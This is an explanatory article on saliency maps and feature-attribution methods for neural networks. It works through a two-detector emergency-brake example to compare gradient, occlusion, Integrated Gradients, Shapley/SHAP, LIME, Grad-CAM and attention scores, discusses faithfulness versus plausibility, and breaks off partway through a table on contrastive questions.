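# Saliency maps and feature attribution as communication between people and AI systems, and their reliability as guidance

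## What is a saliency map, and how can people and machines communicate with one?

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that matter for a decision. The input may be a photograph, a paragraph of text or a frame from a video game, and the map is usually a heatmap laid over it, a few boxes drawn on it, or highlighted words. Computer programs generate these maps to show people which parts of the input influenced an output, and people also draw them to show programs which parts should influence it.

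Suppose a car driven by a neural network brakes as it nears a junction, and its screen shows the scene with a bright patch over the stop sign. The patch gives an engineer a possible reason for the braking. Another car, still in training, drives through the same junction without slowing. Its trainer reviews the recording, labels the action "bad" and draws a box around the stop sign. The trainer's picture is nearly the same as the engineer's, but it carries information from a person to a machine rather than from a machine to a person.

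Researchers have built versions of both. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, trained a driving network at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on about 60 days' worth of human driving. The network takes in an overhead drawing of the surroundings (lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, other vehicles) instead of a camera image, and produces a path for the car together with a heatmap. In their examples, the heatmap highlights stop signs or vehicles ahead when the car slows. When they deleted the other vehicles from one scene, the highlighting shifted from those vehicles to a stop sign. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the stop sign example to motivate EXPAND, a method in which a trainer teaches the system by drawing boxes. They tested it on a small taxi game and Atari Pong, not on a real car.

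### The basic terms

A *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. A *feature* is any part of the input that someone chooses to score separately, such as a pixel, a patch of pixels, or a word. *Feature attribution* gives each feature a score for its importance to a model's output. A *saliency map* displays these scores, or a person's own marks of importance, over the input. The meaning of "importance" varies from method to method, sometimes a lot.

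Unlike a model that labels photographs, a driving model has to keep acting, and each action changes its next input. Researchers call such a system an *agent*. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment. Guan and colleagues use the last four frames of the game, stacked together, because a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent, such as braking. The *reward* is a number the environment returns after an action, such as a high number for good progress or a very low one for a collision. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time.

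A saliency map of a policy concerns a single choice of action. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) use saliency maps to try to identify the information in the current frame that the policy uses to select its action. They make each map by blurring one small region of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changes.

A trainer's map is cruder. In EXPAND it is a list of rectangles, each with a corner, a width and a height, attached to a state, an action and a label of good or bad. Each pixel is either inside a box or outside it. This simple format keeps the trainer's job easy. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account of the method, that a trainer may not know the best steering angle but still know whether the car did the right thing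 and which objects mattered.

### Explanation and guidance

A map from a machine to a person is an *explanation*, a claim about what drove an output, while a map from a person to a machine is *guidance*, a claim about what should drive it, so the two can be wrong in different ways. If the car's map highlights a billboard beside the junction, the map may be accurate even though the driving policy is terrible. If the trainer boxes the billboard, the trainer has made a mistake regardless of how the car works.

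When a heatmap looks odd, a reader can't tell from the heatmap alone whether the problem lies in the network or in the heatmap. Kim and Bansal show cases where the heatmap doesn't highlight the oncoming lanes at an intersection. They suggest that either the network ignored the lanes, or it used them and the heatmap failed to show this.

Guan and colleagues grant that a sentence would be the ideal way to tell an agent about a stop sign. But the agent would already have to understand what a stop sign is, which is a hard problem of its own. Pointing to the sign doesn't require the agent to have that concept. People who label text do something similar when they highlight words. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) describes a *rationale* as the subset of words that justifies a person's chosen label. The term extends naturally to boxes on an image that justify an action.

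Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that exchanging only raw signals, such as saliency regions, puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people once tasks get complex. They want AI systems to also share a vocabulary of objects and concepts with their users. Kambhampati has worked on saliency-based communication himself, as an author of EXPAND, and the criticism seems fair for anything beyond a single decision. For example, a box around a traffic light can't convey the rule "treat this as a stop sign when the power is out".

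In the study of human vision, "saliency" has an older meaning, which causes some confusion, and refers to whatever draws the eye. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) gives the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which people look at automatically, whatever they are doing. Koch and Ullman had proposed a "saliency map" in 1985 as part of a model of how the brain picks the next place to look. Their map gives each location a value for how conspicuous it is, and doesn't explain a decision. A red stop sign scores high on it, and so does a flickering advertisement that drivers should ignore. A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk scores low, despite mattering more than anything else in the scene. Itti and Koch separate this automatic pull from the slower, deliberate attention that depends on a person's task. A trainer who draws boxes uses the deliberate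 kind, while eye-tracking falls somewhere between the two. Some researchers record where people look while they play a game and give that to agents as a human saliency map, although a person who glances at something is not quite saying that it matters.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it, which in practice often means how well it agrees with what they think should matter.

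*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver, using images that show the windshield and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns the rule "brake when the light is on". The rule fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task.

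Two saliency maps could give different explanations of a recorded frame in which the dashboard indicator is on and a pedestrian is crossing. One highlights the indicator. This map is faithful, but most people would take it for a glitch. The other highlights the pedestrian, and is very plausible but false. An engineer given the pedestrian map would put the car on the road, while one given the dashboard map would cover the dashboard and retrain the network. In the example of de Haan and colleagues, the network that never sees the dashboard drives well.

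The car is an illustration, but the same failure has occurred in experiments. De Haan and colleagues printed the previous move as a small number on the screens of Atari games. In Pong, networks shown the number predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than networks without it, but scored worse when they played the game. A faithful saliency map might have exposed this problem, which good predictions on recorded data would not have revealed.

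Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the plausible but unfaithful map than about the other failure. They picture a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. They also insist that nobody can check faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because a person who already understood the model would not need one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, treating the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

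*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, states that an explanation for an image should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other regions. A method can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) describes a steering network with a filter that tests whether each hot spot in the heatmap affects the output, and deletes those that don't before the user sees it. This removes false highlights but can't add influential regions that the heatmap missed.

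Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and researchers have to rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring it an open problem. The proxies can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines established measures that rank the same two explanations of an output in opposite order. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and preferred to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

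### Where the idea came from

Saliency maps come mostly from work on classifiers. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed explaining a single classification by its local gradient, which is how much the probability of a class changes when each input value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to deep networks for images and called the result a class saliency map, which ranks the pixels of one image by their influence on the score for one class. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, and nobody has to outline objects beforehand. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead tested influence directly, by covering part of the image and observing how the classifier's output changed.

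Within a couple of years, researchers were also making saliency maps for game-playing agents. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) includes maps for an agent in a driving game. One part of the agent's network estimates the value of the current state, and it responds to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. Greydanus and colleagues found that gradient maps of agents were generally poor, so they used blurring instead. Researchers have mostly used these maps for exploratory analysis. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically make maps for a few decisions by a single agent and interpret them by eye.

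People first marked important features for machines in text. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used "annotator rationales" to train text classifiers. By 2020, several groups had also trained image models to match human saliency maps. Guan and colleagues applied the idea to agents that learn from a trainer's verdicts. People were already using saliency maps to inspect agents, and Guan and colleagues proposed having the trainer mark the map, making it "a communication channel between RL agents and humans".

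More recently, software has started to take the person's place in this exchange. *$A^3$-VLA* (2026) describes a method for robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Software marks the target object and the robot's body in the image, and training pushes the model to keep a minimum share of its attention on those regions. The minimum is a soft constraint because the software's marks are sometimes wrong.

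### Three tests

An engineer might use a saliency map to decide whether to release a car, and a training algorithm might use one to adjust a policy. In both cases, the map has to represent its source accurately, the receiver has to interpret it correctly, and acting on it has to help.

A machine's map is faithful when it is true to its source. The source of a trainer's map is the trainer's own judgement, so a trainer who would brake for both a stop sign and a cyclist but boxes only the sign has misreported that judgement. EXPAND blurs whatever lies outside the boxes and trains the agent to act as if nothing had changed, so this mistake would teach the agent to disregard the cyclist.

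Understanding is easiest to test in people. In *forward simulation*, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. An engineer who had only the pedestrian map would wrongly expect the copied driver to brake for a pedestrian when the dashboard light is off. For a training algorithm, "understanding" can only mean, loosely, that the model comes to rely on what the trainer marked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with planted shortcuts, using outlines of the relevant object in place of a person's marks. Methods that adjusted the model's saliency maps to fit the outlines raised agreement between the two by up to 14 percentage points on average, but when the shortcuts no longer predicted the answer, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points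 on average.

A saliency map can help people who act on it even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every map they saw would be false. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports a user study in which people who got machine-made saliency maps with a language model's answers did worse than people who got no explanation. The texts were at most 175 words long, so the maps may have saved little reading. The study recommends offering the maps as aids for navigating longer texts and no longer calling them explanations.

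## How are attribution scores computed, and what does each score mean?

An attribution method turns one output into many scores, such as 10,000 for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a single prediction can't determine these scores, because infinitely many sets of scores would add up to it. Every method therefore uses an extra rule about what "important" means, and the rules differ.

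A toy model makes the differences easy to see. Imagine an emergency brake with two obstacle detectors, a camera and a radar. The camera's signal $x_1$ and the radar's signal $x_2$ each run from 0 (clear road) to 1 (certain obstacle), and the braking force is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

Suppose a car brakes in response to signals from a camera and a radar, and braking increases with the signals up to a maximum of 1. When a pedestrian steps out, both signals go to 1 and the car brakes at full force. How much of that braking should be credited to the camera, and how much to the radar? In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network that behaves this way to illustrate *saturation*, where the output has levelled off and small changes to a feature don't affect it.

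The user first has to choose the features (pixels, patches, words) and the output to explain. A classifier usually produces a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" falls, so a map of the probability can differ from a map of the raw score. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

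### The gradient, and gradient times input

The gradient gives feature $i$ the score $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes at the given input when only that feature changes. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a linear model approximates a nonlinear deep network, and the gradient supplies the weights. Their maps show the gradient's absolute value, and for a colour image they keep the largest value among the colour channels. A bright spot can therefore mark a pixel that would raise the output if it were brighter, or one that would lower it.

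For the brake, the two signals add up to 2, well past the point where braking levels off. If the camera's signal drops to 0.99, the sum is 1.99 and the braking force is still 1. A small drop in the radar's signal also leaves the force unchanged, so both gradients are 0.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that engineers regularly inspect it to debug such models. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the product estimates how the output differs from its value at an all-zero input, a reference point the user may not notice. For the brake, the estimate is 1 × 0 = 0 for each detector, although the real difference from an all-zero input is 1.

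The gradient times input score can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10, and then outputs the excess. As the input rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to only 0.01, but the feature's score jumps from 0 to 10.01.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a grey square slides across the image, and the map shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply, and the network's top label becomes "tennis ball". As a formula, the score of a patch is

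$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with the patch replaced}).$$

With the radar switched off, the brake's output is still $\min(1, 1 + 0) = 1$, so the radar scores 1 − 1 = 0. Switching off only the camera gives the same result. Switching off both reduces the output to 0, but single-feature occlusion switches off only one feature at a time. A similar problem could occur at a junction with two stop signs if either is enough to make the car brake. A small square would cover only one sign at a time, so the car would still brake and the map would highlight neither sign.

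The user chooses the size of the patch, the spacing of the positions and what covers the patch. A grey square adds its own shape to the image, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant with random pixel values that is less likely to introduce a new feature. Blurring, which Greydanus and colleagues used on Atari screens, disrupts the image even less. All of these methods produce images unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this alone may cause a score to drop. Occlusion doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it requires running the network once for every position.

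### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

The gradient misses the brake's detectors because it looks only at the end of the story, after the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the input. The *baseline*, written $x'$, is a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. The score is

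$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program fades the image in from black in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages the results. It then multiplies each feature's average by the total change in that feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

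With (0, 0) as the brake's baseline, both signals equal $\alpha$ along the path, and the braking force is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, a small increase in either signal increases the braking force by the same amount, so each gradient is 1. After that, each gradient is 0. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the whole path, and each signal rises from 0 to 1, so the camera and the radar each score 0.5.

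These scores add up to 1, which is the difference between full braking and none. *Completeness* is the property that the scores always sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Integrated Gradients has this property because, over a tiny step, the change in the output is the sum of each gradient times the movement of its feature. Adding up the steps gives the total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness is what gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. A score of 0.5 is half a unit of braking, whereas a gradient is only a rate. Sundararajan and colleagues use this in a chemistry example, where a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Pairs of atoms with a bond between them account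 for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs for −3%.

Completeness fixes only the total, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the brake would also satisfy it. Symmetry rules out this split by requiring equal scores for two features that have interchangeable roles and equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies symmetry.

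*Linearity* requires that when a model is a weighted sum of two others, $f = a f_1 + b f_2$, each feature's score for $f$ is $a$ times its score for $f_1$ plus $b$ times its score for $f_2$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, in which several models vote. If a car averages the braking outputs of two networks, a pixel's score for the averaged output is the average of its scores for the two networks. Signed gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline all have this property, but taking absolute values of the scores breaks it. Some proofs about what attribution can't do use completeness and linearity together as premises.

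Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is near zero, but they add that this isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the map of an elephant photograph could show traces of it. The usual baseline is a black image. A pixel that is already black doesn't differ from that baseline, so the formula gives it a score of 0 however much the network relies on it. For example, black pixels in a pedestrian's clothes would score 0 even if the network used them to detect the pedestrian.

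Changing the baseline changes the scores, even when the model and the input stay the same. If the baseline is (1, 0), where the camera has already triggered full braking, the braking doesn't change and both detectors score 0. A different baseline can also change how the total is divided between features without changing the total itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). From (0, 0), each feature scores 0.5. From (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second has changed. For images, the user could use a blurred copy as the baseline or average over many training images. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used shuffled versions of the same sequence, and they advise choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

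### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory dealt with sharing out the winnings of a team whose members contribute jointly. For attribution, the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. The features arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Since the order of arrival matters, the *Shapley value* is the average credit over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, then

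$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the credit feature $i$ gets when it is added after the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

The brake's two detectors can be added in either order. If the camera is added first, the output rises from $f(0,0) = 0$ to $f(1,0) = 1$, so the camera gets 1. Adding the radar then leaves the output at $f(1,1) = 1$, so the radar gets 0. If the radar is added first, it gets 1 and the camera gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives each detector (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

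SHAP is the best-known version for machine learning. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) replace the fixed baseline with the model's average prediction and define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the features in $S$. If both detectors read 1 in half of the recorded moments and 0 in the other half, average braking is 0.5. That leaves only 0.5 to share, so each detector scores 0.25.

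Lundberg and Lee also prove a uniqueness result for explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. Only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The result holds once the user has decided what "missing" means, and that decision is contentious. Suppose the engineers disconnect the radar, so that braking depends on the camera alone, but the two signals still always agree. If the user fills in a missing signal with values that fit the known signals, a radar reading of 1 implies a camera reading of 1, which raises expected braking, and the disconnected radar scores 0.25. If the user instead draws the missing signal from the records without regard to the known ones, the radar scores 0 and the camera 0.5.

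Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over the two options. Some researchers say the first confuses association with cause, while others say the second tests the model on inputs that never occur. The second seems clearly better for someone debugging the brake, because a part with no wire attached shouldn't get any credit. Someone who wants to know which signals are informative might prefer the first.

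Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so programs for larger inputs usually estimate the values from samples or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Why 0 and 0.5 are both correct

All four methods in the table correctly describe the same brake at the same moment, but their scores differ because they make different comparisons.

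| Method | What it compares with full braking at (1, 1) | Score of each detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a point a tiny distance away | 0 |
| Single-feature occlusion | (0, 1) for the camera, (1, 0) for the radar | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | the straight line from (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | every on/off combination, in both orders | 0.5 |

An engineer who wants to know whether a slightly stronger camera signal would have made the car brake harder needs the gradient. It is correctly 0, because the car wouldn't have braked harder. To find out whether the car would have stopped with a broken radar, the engineer can use occlusion. That score is also correctly 0, because the car would still have stopped. An investigator who wants to divide the difference between full braking and no braking among the detectors needs scores that add up to 1, with equal shares for two equal detectors.

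Readers can draw wrong conclusions when they mistake one kind of score for another. If they take the two zeros to mean that neither detector matters and remove both, they will lose braking entirely. It is also wrong to read 0.5 as meaning that braking would fall by half without the radar, because it wouldn't fall at all. Some of the disagreement that researchers have measured between methods on real networks may arise because the methods' scores measure different things.

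Even two complete methods can give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

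### LIME

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the model near a single input with a simpler one. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and makes many variants of the input by greying out random patches or deleting random words. It runs the model on each variant, then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which pieces are present. Each variant is weighted by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Each piece's score is its coefficient in the formula. The formula can use only a limited number of pieces, ten in one of the paper's image examples, so that a person can understand it.

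The brake example shows how much $\sigma$ matters. The brake has only four variants, and its output is 1 when at least one detector is on and 0 when both are off. If all four variants count equally, the best linear fit gives each detector a coefficient of 0.5. If each missing detector cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, the coefficient drops to 0.2. As the weights of distant variants approach 0, the variant with both detectors off has less and less effect on the fit, and the coefficient also approaches 0. Changing $\sigma$ alone therefore moves LIME's score for each detector from its Shapley value of 0.5 towards its occlusion score of 0.

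Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the linear fit return Shapley values exactly. These weights force the fit to be exact when every feature is present and when none is. They built Kernel SHAP, a widely used method of estimating SHAP scores, on this result. They consider LIME's own weights to be chosen by rule of thumb.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. No list of patches can explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". And if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, a linear formula may not be faithful to it, although the user can check how well the formula fits the variants.

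### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

The methods so far score the input directly. Grad-CAM scores an inner layer and projects the result back onto the image. It is for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, normally use the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects but still have a location. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $y$ is the raw score of the chosen class, the calculation is

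$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The first step averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, which measures how strongly the map's pattern raises or lowers the class score. The second step adds up the feature maps using those weights and sets negative totals to zero, because they probably belong to other classes. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image and overlays it.

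A high value in a Grad-CAM map means that patterns favouring the class occur in that region. The values don't add up to the output, and Grad-CAM can't score the brake because it has no feature maps. The user chooses the layer and the output, which can be a class or a word in a caption. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat. A Grad-CAM map looks much like an occlusion map and takes far less computation. But the grid in the networks tested is only 14 by 14, too coarse to show whether the network recognised a tiger cat by its stripes.

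*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards through the whole network from the output score, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) call relevance in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same method to words.

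Keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that preserves the total but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against it. They define the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so a user has to choose the rule for each layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the method reduces to gradient times input when it uses the most basic rule and the network has units with piecewise linear responses.

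Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, also works backwards, but passes down differences from a baseline. It gives each of the brake's detectors 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both backward methods can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Integrated Gradients avoids this because it uses only gradients of the function. The objection is serious if the scores are meant to describe what function a network computes, but less serious if they are meant to trace how one particular network computes it.

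### Attention weights

Many networks, including most language models, contain a mechanism called attention. At each step it computes a set of weights, which determine how much information to take from each word or image patch. The weights are easy to display as a heatmap and require no extra computation, because the network has already produced them.

An attention weight describes one stage of the computation and, unlike the other scores, doesn't compare the output with anything. Information can also reach the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that reads text word by word and has a memory as well as attention. A word with a low attention weight can still influence the output through the memory. In a network with many layers, the later weights also apply to mixtures of words rather than single words. Attention rollout, which Sarpong and Commey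 describe, is meant to correct for this by multiplying the weights through all the layers, but it still leaves out everything the network does between them.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything at all. Sarpong and Commey recount that critics found alternative weights that produced the same or nearly the same predictions, which suggests that the original weights weren't the reason for those predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed ways to test it. Their reply seems reasonable, but it means an attention map is still a hypothesis to be tested, for example by removing the highlighted words and running the model again.

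## What can highlighted inputs say about a model's reasoning, and what can they not?

A saliency map can express location, relative weight and sometimes sign, but even a perfectly faithful map leaves out a great deal.

### Where, but not what

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a person "angry", and the map highlights the face. The network may have responded to the expression, the redness of the skin, or the shape of the jaw. All three occupy the same pixels, so the map could look the same in each case.

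*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages. Its maps highlight the eye region for a small child, an adult of about 30 and a person over 60. Something around the eyes must differ between the three, but the maps don't show what. In another network, which identifies bird species, the map for a woodpecker called the northern flicker highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. The maps for nearly all the birds highlight the head or upper body, so someone could look at dozens of them without learning how the network tells the species apart.

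In text, too, a highlight shows where a change could matter, but not which change would alter the answer. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with "Mexican" highlighted. The classifier might treat the word as a nationality or as a kind of food. A reader who doesn't know which can't predict what would happen if the word were "Indian" or "fish".

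### Combinations, absences and goals

Maps also leave out how the parts of an input work together. In the emergency brake from the previous section, either the camera or the radar could trigger full braking alone, and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave each detector 0.5. If the brake instead needs both detectors, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, both methods still give each detector 0.5 when both signals are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). The two maps are identical, even though a broken radar would disable the brake only in the second car.

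Saliency maps also leave out the effect of features that are absent from the input. A doctor may rule out a disease because a symptom is missing, and networks can learn to use absences too. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. For an image without one, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels. The map correctly showed that those pixels raised the score for "no green pixel", but it could not show that a green pixel would have lowered it.

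Hesse and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last main layer of one network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen for activating the channel least lowered it to 0.03. When a channel responded to one breed of dog, features of similar breeds often suppressed it. A picture of an Irish setter can therefore score highly partly because it shows no spaniel's snout.

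Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for a class on images of *other* classes. On an image with a green pixel, for example, the map for "no green pixel" gives that pixel a negative score. The extra maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training in one of their experiments, which used photographs of skin lesions. Every benign lesion in the training set had a coloured patch beside it. A common way to remove such a shortcut is to penalise the network whenever its map for the correct class highlights the patch. After this training, the network still seemed to treat a *missing* patch as a sign of cancer. Adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions cut its accuracy on them from 88% to 17%. When the training also penalised the patch's score for "malignant" on benign pictures, accuracy fell from 88% to 43%. Hesse and colleagues consider the bias removed, because average accuracy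 on pictures without patches matched that of a network trained without the shortcut. But the drop to 43% suggests that the patch still strongly affected the network's predictions.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a similar problem with watermarks planted in bird photographs. Saliency maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

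A saliency map also doesn't show an agent's goal. If the map highlights a door for a delivery robot, the robot may be heading for the door, avoiding it or using it as a landmark. If it highlights a tunnel through the bricks in the Atari game Breakout, that doesn't show that the agent was trying to dig one.

### Which question does the map answer?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the example of a language model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary map usually puts the most weight on the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. A contrastive map highlights "dog" when the question is why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", and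 "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

A *contrastive* map explains the difference between two outputs. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's output for the next word $y$ given the text $x$, the gradient for input word $i$ becomes

$$\nabla_{x_i}\big[\,q(\text{barking} \mid x) - q(\text{crying} \mid x)\,\big].$$

The word "from" supports both verbs, so much of its influence cancels out in the subtraction. The subtraction also works for methods that delete words and measure the effect.

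Yin and Neubig tested these maps on sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps generally highlighted the deciding word more strongly than ordinary maps did, and the ordinary maps didn't always beat random scores. This comparison mainly tests plausibility, because a model could choose the right pronoun for some other reason. In their forward simulation test, contrastive maps also helped people predict which of two words the model would choose.

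The level of category matters too. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that the texture of a husky's fur may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it saw a dog and not a cat. They classify questions by whether they name an alternative and by whether they concern a single class or a group:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
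|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why sports car? | Why car? |
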